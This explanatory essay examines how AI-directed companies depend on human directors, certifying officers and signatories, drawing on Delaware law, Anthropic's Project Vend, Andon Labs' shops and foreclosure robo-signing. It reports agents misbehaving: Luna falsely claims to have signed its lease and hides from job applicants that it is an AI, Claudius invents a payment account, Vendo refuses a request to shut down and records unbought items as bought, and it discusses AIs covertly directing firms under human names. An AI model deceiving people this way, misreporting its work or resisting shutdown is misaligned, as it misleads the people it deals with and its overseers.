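# How far an AI-directed company depends on human officers, signatories and employees

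## Which company acts need a human being

In an AI-directed company, an AI makes the main decisions, whoever formally holds the offices. Company law developed on the assumption that the officeholders make those decisions, with directors voting, executives running the business and employees carrying out instructions, and that courts and regulators know whom to pursue when something goes wrong. If an AI takes over the decisions, most of these people keep their positions, but their role becomes putting the AI's decisions into effect. The company depends on them more for some acts than for others.

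Most boards still use AI as an assistant. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that boards use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026) reports that 49% of directors are already reviewing which board decisions should remain with humans, while nearly half of public companies have not yet formally enabled AI in board work.

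Suppose an AI now directs a Delaware corporation whose shares trade on an American exchange. It decides that the company should borrow money, buy a smaller firm and sue a rival.

When a company takes out a loan, the AI can compare lenders, negotiate the rate and draft the agreement. But the bank will not open an account until it has checked the identity of at least one human who runs the company, and it will normally want a board resolution approving the debt and a named executive's signature. The chief executive and the finance chief must then each certify the quarterly accounts that include the debt.

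If the company buys the firm through a merger, the boards of both merging corporations have to approve the agreement, and only human beings can sit on a Delaware board. If it buys the shares for cash instead, an executive with enough authority can sign, although the sellers' lawyers will usually ask for proof of that authority. A large deal also needs an antitrust filing, which an officer or director certifies under penalty of perjury. The lawsuit needs a licensed lawyer to sign the court papers and witnesses to swear to the facts.

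Each of these people is a required intermediary, meaning that the company cannot do a particular thing, by law or in practice, unless that person acts.

### How a company acts at all

A company is a legal person. It can own property, owe money and sue in its own name, separately from its owners, but only through somebody else's acts that the law counts as the company's. A corporation's board of directors has final authority over it. The board appoints officers, the senior executives such as the chief executive and the finance chief, to run the company under it. A signatory is a person who signs to commit the company or to vouch for a document. Signatories can bind the company if the board has given them authority, or if the company has led an outsider to reasonably believe they have it. In a small firm, one human may be director, officer and signatory at once.

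Directors and officers owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. Mojica, in *AI In The C-Suite*, describes the two main ones in Delaware. The duty of care requires directors and officers to inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them before making a decision. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the shareholders' interests above their own. The business judgment rule limits how courts enforce these duties, because courts presume that directors acted in good faith for the company and do not review the wisdom of their decisions.

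Delaware judges are also lenient about oversight. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors are liable for failing to oversee the company only if the failure was systematic. Mojica imagines a board whose AI monitoring system catches unlawful kickbacks 40% of the time, and concludes that the directors might well escape liability because they had a system, even if it was weak. An AI cannot owe fiduciary duties because it is not a legal person, so in an AI-directed company those duties stay with the humans on the board. They require rather little of a director who has installed some form of supervision and then left it alone.

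### Directors must be natural persons

Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* (2024), a board consists of one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company or other entity that the law treats as a person. Nearly 68.2% of the Fortune 500 had their legal home in Delaware in 2022, according to figures that Mojica cites. *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on California corporate law, notes that California and Nevada have the same requirement, and that Nevada directors must also be at least 18. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person, and companies may fill the other seats. An AI is neither a human nor a company, so it cannot hold any of these seats.

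Several legal scholars want to change this. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, argues that many of the reasons for the rule are historical, that the usual justifications fail, and that corporations should be free to choose AI directors as well as humans and organisations. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, favourably reviews an article by Zhaoyi Li, who suggests that an AI agent could fill a human-like decision-making role in corporate governance. Delaware now has a draft for a separate kind of entity managed by an AI, the artificial intelligence company or AIC, which Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026) describes as a step towards the "AI corporation".

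*Codifying Command* (Kelley, 2026) examines three ways around the rule that a director must be a natural person: giving the AI a power of attorney, placing it inside a corporate "wrapper", and adopting bylaws that delegate decisions to it. None of them gives an AI a director's seat and vote. A power of attorney could let an AI's output commit the company to contracts, but it could not cast a director's vote, because Delaware directors cannot vote by proxy. A corporate wrapper cannot be a director because it is not a natural person either. Bylaws that delegate decisions face a different obstacle, since Delaware courts have long refused to enforce arrangements that substantially remove directors' duty to use their own best judgment. Founders who want no board at all can instead form a limited liability company (LLC), which is governed mostly by private agreement.

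The natural-person rule requires directors to be human but sets almost no requirements for what they do. A Delaware board can have a single member, and section 141(f) lets directors act without meeting if they all consent, which they can do by electronic message. A director can even consent up to 60 days in advance, with the approval taking effect when a stated event occurs, and can revoke that consent until then. In a private company, one person who occasionally answers an email can therefore do everything that Delaware law requires of the buyer's board in a merger. The company in the example needs more people, because the American exchanges generally require a listed company to have an audit committee of at least three independent directors, and Delaware law can also require a vote of the buyer's shareholders on a merger. Its directors can still all consent by email, however. Approving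 the agreement without reading it may breach their duty of care, but the breach comes to light only if someone sues, and by then the company has bought the firm.

### Accounts that someone must certify

Another reason some documents need a human is that the law attaches a personal punishment to the signature. The clearest American case is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and finance chief of any company that files regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures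 that bring important information to them, and confirm that they have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about any fraud by management.

Under section 906, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not comply faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the officer does so wilfully, the limits rise to $5 million and twenty years. The act doesn't need to specify a "natural person", because only a human being can serve a prison term.

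An AI may still do all the work behind the certificate, including keeping the ledgers, drafting the report and testing the controls. The two officers can sign what it produces if they have reviewed it and believe it. The threat of prison gives them more reason to check it carefully than a director who consents by email has. But the penalties depend on what the officer knew, so an officer whom the AI has misled has committed no crime and has no reason to fear prison. The requirement also applies only to companies that file with the regulator, so the company in the example could in most cases stop producing the certificates if it bought back its shares and left the stock market.

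### What banks and other counterparties insist on

Since 2018, a US Treasury rule has required banks to identify, for most corporate customers, anyone who owns 25% or more of the company and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it. The rule binds the bank, so a company has to provide this information only if it wants an account. An AI-directed company would presumably name its chief executive as the individual in control. If the chief executive merely passes on the AI's decisions, the form misleads the bank about who directs the company even though the title is accurate, and a clerk can't detect this by checking a passport.

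Other demands come from habit or caution. Lenders ask for board resolutions and specimen signatures, and sellers ask for certificates that the signatory holds office. American law lets them do so. The U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* (the E-SIGN Act) does not oblige any private party to accept electronic records, and a supplier can insist on ink signatures and a meeting in person.

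Some documents must be notarised because a statute requires it, as for many property records, and others only because the other party does. In either case, the E-SIGN Act lets the notary work electronically, but the record still needs the electronic signature "of the person authorized to perform those acts".

A requirement for a human is easiest to remove when it comes from a counterparty's preference, because no legislature has to act. To borrow money, for example, the company needs only one lender that is willing to deal with software, at least for the parts of the transaction that no rule covers.

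### Contracts that no human has seen

For a quarter of a century, contracts in the United States have not needed a human on each side to agree to them. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without review by an individual. Section 14 allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the terms they reached.

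The drafters' official comments reconcile this with older contract law, which requires an intention to be bound, by finding that intention in the programming and use of the machine. They treat an electronic agent as a tool, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results. Their examples, from the early web, are an online bookseller whose website takes and confirms an order, and a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer when stocks fall within set limits. But the drafters also foresaw programs that would act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

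The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule. A contract does not fail merely because an electronic agent formed it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. "Person" includes a corporation, so a company can become party to a contract through its AI without any employee taking part. In the running example, the AI could hire consultants, rent servers and order goods in the company's name without human supervision.

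The statutes do not extend to the larger company acts, however. Delaware's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* excludes transactions to the extent that the state's General Corporation Law governs them, so section 14 does not let an AI replace a board's vote on a merger. It also excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the body of state law that covers promissory notes, bank payments and security for loans. Those fields have their own rules for electronic dealing, so the exclusion does not by itself make a human necessary. For the bank loan, section 14 may settle how the parties agreed to lend and repay, while other law governs the collateral and the movement of the money.

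Rules from the early days of online shopping may also not fit today's agents. Guests on Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026), a podcast for consumer-finance lawyers, argued that assent, notice and authorisation become much harder to apply when an autonomous system acts within broad limits set by its user. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) adds that attribution is difficult in practice, because current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but not who gave it legal authority or whether that person had the right to do so.

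The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) gives some idea of how a court might proceed. Two firms' programs had traded cryptocurrencies with no human directly involved. After a software error, some trades went through at about 250 times the market rate, and Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed them. The court held Quoine liable for the reversal, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. Quoine had argued mistake, a defence that depends on what the other side knew. Neither program knew anything, so the majority considered the programmer's knowledge instead. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) summarises the test as whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a party acting under a mistake would ever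 accept the offer.

That reasoning worked because the programs always produced the same output from the same input and could not develop responses of their own. A modern AI agent can, and its builders may never have had the particular offer in mind. Courts will have to find another human whose knowledge counts, or decide without one. Still, the Singapore dispute was about which mistakes excuse a party. The court enforced the contracts even though machines had made them, and the American statutes also support enforcing such contracts, so everyday commerce can already proceed without a human intermediary.

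### What directors may hand over, and whose advice protects them

A board usually meets only occasionally, so somebody else has to do most of the managing. Section 141(a) of the Delaware Code allows this by letting the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. Directors can leave daily decisions to officers and give wide powers to a committee, which may have a single member. But a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve a merger that shareholders have to vote on, so those matters go back to the full board.

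The same section lets the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, give the board's powers to another "person or persons". It omits the word "natural" here, so another company might be able to do the board's work. An AI would not obviously qualify, because present law does not treat it as a person of any kind.

Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. It also covers good-faith reliance on anyone else whom the company selected with reasonable care, on matters that the director reasonably believes to be within that person's expert competence. A director who relies on an investment bank's valuation when approving the purchase of the smaller firm is likely to be protected even if the valuation turns out to be wrong.

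The law is unsettled on whether a director who follows an AI's valuation has the same protection. Mojica found that every case under section 141(e) so far concerned information from humans, and argues that AI fits none of the listed categories because it is not an officer, an employee, a committee or an expert who can bear responsibility. On the wording alone, that is the better reading. But there are ways to bring AI output within the section. If the finance chief presents the AI's analysis as a report from the finance department, the directors are relying on an officer. Figures that an AI has entered in the ledger are arguably records of the corporation. And a firm that sells AI valuations is a "person" in the broad legal sense, so a board that chose the vendor carefully can at least argue that the section protects it.

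Mojica also asks about the expert who relied on AI without the board's knowledge, which must already be common. The good-faith test seems to protect a director who relied on such an expert, though no court has ruled on this.

A director who lost the protection of section 141(e) would not be liable for that reason alone, but would have to rely on the business judgment rule and, if challenged, show a reasonable effort to understand the decision. The present uncertainty therefore mildly encourages boards to have a human put their name to the AI's advice, which adds an intermediary without ensuring that the person has checked anything.

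### Three ways an AI can direct a firm

How much these people matter depends on what they know about where decisions come from. An AI may manage the company openly. The owners acknowledge its role, employees take instructions from it, and the humans in office know that their task is to carry out or ratify its decisions. They cannot later plead ignorance, and even if they consent casually, they understand the arrangement they are consenting to.

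An AI may instead be an adviser whose advice the board always follows, though the directors still formally make the decisions. The best-known early example is VITAL, a machine-learning program to which a Hong Kong venture fund gave a board seat in 2014. Jain, in *Can Indian company law accommodate AI directors?*, recalls the managing partner's statement that the firm would not make an investment without the program's support. The seat was largely symbolic, and the partner described a power to veto investments, which is less than a power to direct the firm. But a board that in practice never departs from its adviser's recommendations has handed over its decisions, even though it still votes on them. Under British law, a person whose instructions the directors are accustomed to follow is a shadow director and has legal duties. The definition covers only persons, so it may apply to whoever operates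 the AI but not to the AI.

This arrangement can arise without anyone choosing it. Jørgensen and Heide describe directors as part-time overseers who have limited time and rely heavily on the information management presents. If an AI writes the board papers, ranks the options and drafts the resolution, the directors may vote freely, but only after the AI has narrowed their options to one.

Last, an AI may direct the firm covertly. An executive presents the AI's decisions as their own, or the AI sends instructions under a human's name, and the people who carry them out believe they are working for a human. There is little evidence about whole companies run this way, but we would expect little even if they existed. Blycha and colleagues write that AI agents are now at work inside most organisations without official approval, and that directors are frequently unaware of them. They offer this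 as their understanding and give no measurement. An unapproved agent that answers customer emails is also very different from one that runs the company. Still, if they are right, many boards could not list the software that already acts in their company's name.

### Four questions for every case

The first question about any intermediary is whether the company needs that person, and if so, whether the need comes from a statute, a threat of punishment or another party's preference. A company needs a director for a merger, for example, but can order office chairs without any human involvement.

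The next question is whether the person would notice that an AI was directing the company. They would already know if the AI's role was acknowledged. If it was hidden, noticing would depend on how much of the business they saw, and a finance chief who evaluates the internal controls sees far more than a notary who checks one identity document.

Some people who noticed that an AI was directing the company would have strong reasons to refuse its instructions, because of their fiduciary duties and the penalties of Sarbanes-Oxley. Others would have a salary to protect, or would see nothing wrong with instructions that were lawful and possibly better than the previous management's. The law is little guide to how people in these posts behave, so the evidence has to come from cases, many of which involve no AI.

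Human refusals differ in how effectively they can stop the company. A board can block a merger by voting it down, but in most Delaware corporations the holders of a majority of the shares can remove directors without giving a reason and elect others. The block therefore lasts only while the shareholders support it or no willing replacement can be found. If a bank declines a loan, the company can try another. Two certifying officers who both refuse to sign are harder to bypass, because the report is due on a fixed date and the regulator and investors will notice if it does not arrive.

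## Shops run by AI agents: Project Vend and Andon Market

The clearest examples so far of an AI openly running a business are a few small shops set up by Andon Labs, a start-up that tests the safety of AI systems, first with the AI developer Anthropic and later on its own. An AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by itself using tools such as email and a web browser, makes each shop's daily decisions, and people do the tasks it cannot. Nearly all of these people know that their manager is an AI. The trials can therefore show which humans such a business needs and how they treat the AI's instructions, but they provide very little evidence about whether people would detect a hidden AI manager.

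### From losses to profit in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) began in spring 2025 with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in the company's San Francisco office. A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran the shop under the nickname Claudius. Anthropic told it to make a profit, and said that it owned a vending machine and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose what to stock and set the prices. It could also search the web, keep notes and talk on Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs employees restocked the fridge. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so they also played the wholesaler, without Claudius knowing. The first phase therefore could not show whether real suppliers would deal with an AI.

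Claudius started with $1,000 and had less than $800 after a month, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, it stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. According to Anthropic, it also claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons.

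In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5 instead of 3.7. It could now see what each item had cost, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before it quoted them, which raised prices and lengthened waits but made both more realistic. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

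Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots, so Cash was a poor substitute for an independent finance chief.

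Claudius still could not pay for anything. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that the agent would always have to check with a human before buying. No law or supplier required this check, and Anthropic could have dropped it at any time.

### Staff who corrected the agent and staff who fooled it

Three incidents in the second phase show how much the employees mattered. In the first, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash was enthusiastic and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen, while the engineer would pay the shop if it had fallen. Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts in the United States, and Cash cancelled the plan.

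When an employee reported seeing people take items from the fridge without paying, Claudius offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. Claudius backed down, adding that Cash would have had to approve the job anyway.

The agents did not have to go through either of the employees who stepped in. The employees could correct them because they saw the conversations and knew something the agents had missed. If a company's agent negotiated by private email, no bystander would see the conversation. The rule that a human must approve purchases might not have caught the onion contract either, since the shop would have owed nothing until January.

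The last incident began when Claudius held a vote on a name for its new manager. One employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". Another claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for this name, then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. A vote among customers cannot appoint a company's officers, but the project's overseers had to put Cash back in charge because the agent had lost track of who its manager was.

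Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful. The same trait probably explains why the corrections worked so easily. Claudius and Cash gave up the onion contract as soon as a colleague called it illegal, and they might have given up a lawful one just as quickly. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested the system in their newsroom, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). So Anthropic employees' influence over Claudius is weak evidence that staff could restrain an agent that was harder to persuade.

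### A shop with a lease and a payroll

Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the vending machine had done so well that it became "a bit boring". In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs took the premises on a three-year lease and left an agent called Luna to set up a shop there and run it profitably (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. It also has email, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to Stan, but on Claude Opus 4.8 according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).

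Luna and the people around it divided the work as follows.

| What Luna did alone | What people did |
|---|---|
| Chose the concept, brand, prices and opening hours | Signed the lease |
| Selected and ordered the stock | Obtained the permits |
| Found contractors, including a muralist | Supplied the money and the card |
| Wrote and posted the job adverts | Formally employed the staff |
| Interviewed applicants by phone | Handled goods and looked after the shop floor |
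| Decided whom to hire | Reviewed and carried out a dismissal |

The left-hand column contains nearly everything a shopkeeper would consider running the business, while the right-hand column is mostly legal responsibility and physical work. A landlord wants a tenant it can hold to the lease and may insist on a human signature, and Luna cannot be an employer because it is not a legal person. Andon Market's website describes the shop as "AI-owned" and attributes its motto to "Luna, Owner", but Andon Labs legally holds the lease and employs the staff. Legal forms that would let an agent manage a firm in its own right are still mostly drafts.

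Luna has also falsely said that it signed the lease itself. A supplier or new employee who believed this could think the agent has powers it lacks.

Luna's silence towards job applicants was more serious. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarises Andon's launch announcement, Luna chose not to tell candidates that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring them. The applicants are the only people in the trial who might have dealt with Luna as they would with a human manager. Once hired, they would almost certainly have learned the truth, because the shop advertises its AI owner. A firm that wanted to hide its AI could recruit in the same way without that publicity.

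Accounts conflict on how independently Luna works. Luna writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is uncertain. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, concluded after a visit that Luna still needs humans to "rubber stamp" any decision. An agent's description of its own work is poor evidence, and a reporter in the shop sees little of the ordering and emails. Perhaps people approve many decisions but seldom change them, in which case Luna directs the shop in practice even though its founders could overrule it.

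Luna has not run the shop successfully. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that soon after the opening Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

### Permits and eggs in Stockholm

At Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened in mid-April 2026, the agent handled more of the official paperwork than in San Francisco, where people had dealt with the permits. The Stockholm agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona arranged contracts for electricity and internet, opened accounts with wholesalers and secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

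According to Andon's account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona applied to the police for the seating permit through an online service that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic ID. Mona enclosed its own sketch of the street, which it had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision and later granted it. If the service had required BankID, a person would have had to log in. The need for a human intermediary can therefore depend on how an office designed its website, even when the law on permits is the same.

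Willison objects that the police and the suppliers never agreed to take part in an experiment. When Mona makes a mistake, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison argues that a human should approve outgoing actions that affect other people. But because the suppliers and the police hadn't signed up for the experiment, their responses are some of the most useful evidence from the trials. Andon's founders wanted the agent to succeed, while these outsiders had no stake in the experiment and still processed what Mona sent them. It is unclear whether they knew that an AI had sent it.

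Mona hired its baristas after phone interviews and manages them through Slack. According to the account quoted on Hacker News, it often messages them at midnight and asks them to pick up supplies on their way to work. Messages outside working hours are frowned upon in Sweden, but Petersson told Lichtenberg that the café had passed an inspection by the labour authorities. Andon Labs is answerable for the staff's working conditions, so it can get into trouble for how Mona manages them.

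The baristas have spent much of their time dealing with Mona's orders. It bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas explained that they could not cook them, it suggested a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. They set up a shelf called the "Hall of Shame" to show customers Mona's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. When Mona missed the bakeries' deadline, the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. Andon's Hanna Petersson attributes the ordering problems to the agent's limited memory, which makes it forget what it has already bought.

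The baristas usually learned of a bad order when it arrived, so they could adapt to it or make fun of it but not prevent it. Anthropic's employees saw the onion contract while Claudius was still discussing it, so they could intervene earlier. By May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, although much of the spending was on one-time setup costs.

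### Dismissal and disobedience

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, the first dismissal by an AI boss that the company knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna's own staff handbook prescribed a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. Before the dismissal, Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training over several months, but it had lost track of the handbook and taken no further action.

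Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna itself thought a human should have the conversation with the employee. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suspects that the founders led the agent to its decision, and their question was indeed leading. The episode shows that someone can lose a job on an AI's recommendation, but not that an AI has dismissed a worker without the humans in charge or against their wishes.

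Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and said that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. Petersson told the business magazine *Inc.*, in a report reprinted by The Star, that a human manager would have acted much sooner, but also worried that developers are training models to be "more ruthless". Luna was not very rigorous in choosing a replacement, recommending a candidate who had missed the first interview and who Andon thought might be underqualified.

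The dismissed employee had already disobeyed Luna. Barmann recounts that Luna approved a trip to buy snacks with the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee announced a trip to the store when nobody else was there to watch the shop, and Luna replied "STOP".

Felix Carson, a more conscientious colleague, also ignores some instructions, according to comments to *IEEE Spectrum* that Slashdot quotes. When Luna asks Carson to check something in the back room, Carson sometimes stays on the sales floor to avoid leaving it unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asks Carson to remove it. Carson calls Luna a "decent manager" that is flexible about time off, but also says "It's almost like I'm running the store". An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called the AI boss "a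 damn near non-entity" and said the job was the easiest they had ever had.

Staff have refused instructions, but for convenience or out of common sense. No employee at the shop or the café is reported to have refused an order because it came from an AI, or because it was illegal or harmful. They may have had no occasion to, since the agents mostly asked them to move stock, make coffee and buy supplies. Workers at Andon Market also risked little by disobeying, because Andon Labs guarantees their pay and has promised that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Workers whose wages did depend on the agent would have more reason to obey it.

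### Agents that are harder to fool

A later trial suggests that agents are becoming harder to deceive. Before a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs let about 25 editors and reporters at *Fortune* give orders to Vendo, an agent that was buying items for attendees. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior colleagues and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected it, along with requests for firearms and marijuana. But it also lost track of several orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference.

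A *Fortune* employee also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control back to a human, and Vendo refused. The employee was a customer with no evident authority over the agent, so the refusal is not evidence that Vendo would have resisted its operators. Claudius might well have agreed to the same request. But an agent that doubts what employees tell it can also dismiss a truthful warning. The colleague who knew about the Onion Futures Act had no official authority either, and stopped the contract only because the agents heeded the warning.

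Anthropic and Google have since released much stronger models than those that ran these shops, so the mistakes with eggs and discounts are a poor guide to what an agent would do today. A stronger model would still depend legally on people. In these trials, Andon Labs' founders willingly signed the lease and employed the staff because they wanted to see an AI run a business. Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* advertises the company's aim as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". That aim gives the company a reason to play down its own part, as Petersson did in June when he spoke of businesses with no human decision-makers. Two months later, people at Andon Labs prompted, reviewed and carried out Luna's first dismissal.

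In September 2026 the company announced Pion, a platform that lets others hand a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking. It is a research preview with a waiting list. Users will still have to provide a person or company to hold the lease and employ the staff, but they may be much less interested than a safety start-up in reviewing the agents' decisions.

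## People paid to sign: foreclosure affidavits and nominee directors

Andon Labs' founders wanted Luna's shop to exist, so they had their own reasons to take on its lease. A company that needs thousands of signatures, or a director who will ask no questions, can pay for either. American mortgage companies employed staff to sign sworn statements for the courts, and company-formation agents supply directors who hold office in name only. Neither trade depended on AI, but both show how much people check when they are paid only to sign.

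### What the affidavits swore to

When American homeowners stop paying a mortgage, the servicer, which collects the payments, can foreclose, taking the home to recover the debt. *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General of the US housing department (HUD), counts 23 states and other jurisdictions where this requires a full court proceeding. Judges there routinely decided such cases without a trial, relying on an affidavit instead of a witness. An affidavit is a written statement that the signer swears to before a notary, who is supposed to watch the signing and confirm the signer's identity.

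In a foreclosure affidavit, an employee of the servicer generally swore that the servicer owned or held the mortgage, that the borrower was behind on payments, and that the employee knew these facts personally. Jeffrey Stephan, a "limited signing officer" at GMAC Mortgage, which later became Ally Financial, signed the affidavit in a case against Nicolle Bradbury, a homeowner in Maine. He also swore in it that he had custody of the loan records and that a true copy of the loan note was attached.

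### A minute for each document

The *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken by Bradbury's lawyer that June, describes how Stephan signed affidavits. Outside law firms drafted them, filled in the figures and uploaded them. Stephan's team of 14 printed them, stamped his name and title on them and brought them to him. Stephan compared the sums with GMAC's computer records, looked at the due date and the borrower's name, and signed. He did not read the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest of an affidavit was true. His training for the job had consisted of three days beside another team leader.

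Six months earlier, in the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) for a Florida case, he had estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month, which allows about 58 seconds each in a month of 160 working hours. In the Maine case he estimated 6,000 to 8,000 a month, or about 400 a day, which allows 72 seconds each over eight hours. Yet he said that a summary-judgment affidavit, the kind used to win a case without a trial, took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. The folders also held simpler papers, such as deeds, so he may have spent five minutes on some affidavits, but only if he spent a few seconds on each of the other documents.

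Everyone in the chain relied on somebody else. Stephan accepted documents at face value because his team had reviewed them. The team did not compare them with the records because it trusted the lawyers. The lawyers were drafting affidavits because the court wanted a sworn statement from someone at the servicer. ProPublica's *Read the depositions that sparked the foreclosure scandal* quotes a signer at Chase who had no personal knowledge of the documents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

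Stephan's staff took his signed affidavits to notaries in the department. The notaries were supposed to check the signer, but they certified that he had appeared before them when he had not. When he was asked in Florida whether a notary who thought something was improper had any way to raise it, he said he did not know.

According to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), Wells Fargo's signers handled up to 600 documents a day, and its notaries up to 1,000. Some notaries lent out their stamps or notarised pages that nobody had signed. The bank gave signers the title "vice president of loan documentation" solely so that they could sign. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. In a 2008 email, signers were told to return each morning's documents by noon and advised to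 set aside 30 minutes a day for the task. They often had more than 100 documents to sign, which would leave less than 18 seconds for each.

Several Wells Fargo employees complained to their superiors that they were swearing to things they had not verified and could not cope with the workload. Management responded by shortening the deadlines. One midlevel manager then began a two-week trial in which she and her staff read and verified each affidavit before signing it, to show how many people the job required. Senior management found out within days because affidavits were piling up, and ordered her to go back to signing without reading.

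### Questions under oath

The practice came to light because opposing lawyers could make the signers answer questions. ABA Journal's *Humble Maine Home, Ex-Lender Lawyer at Epicenter of Storm Over Defective Docs* describes how Thomas Cox, who had once handled foreclosures for lenders, took on Bradbury's case. By then the court had approved the foreclosure, and only the amount owed was in dispute. Stephan had already been questioned in Florida, and Cox questioned him again. Fannie Mae, the government-backed mortgage company that had brought the case, asked the judge to keep the new transcript from the public, but the judge refused.

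In September 2010 Ally suspended evictions in 23 states, and several other servicers paused foreclosures that autumn. In February 2012 the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 state attorneys general, according to HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012). About $20 billion was to help borrowers and $5 billion was cash, including $1.5 billion for people who had lost their homes. The settlement also covered deceptive offers to modify loans and other abuses.

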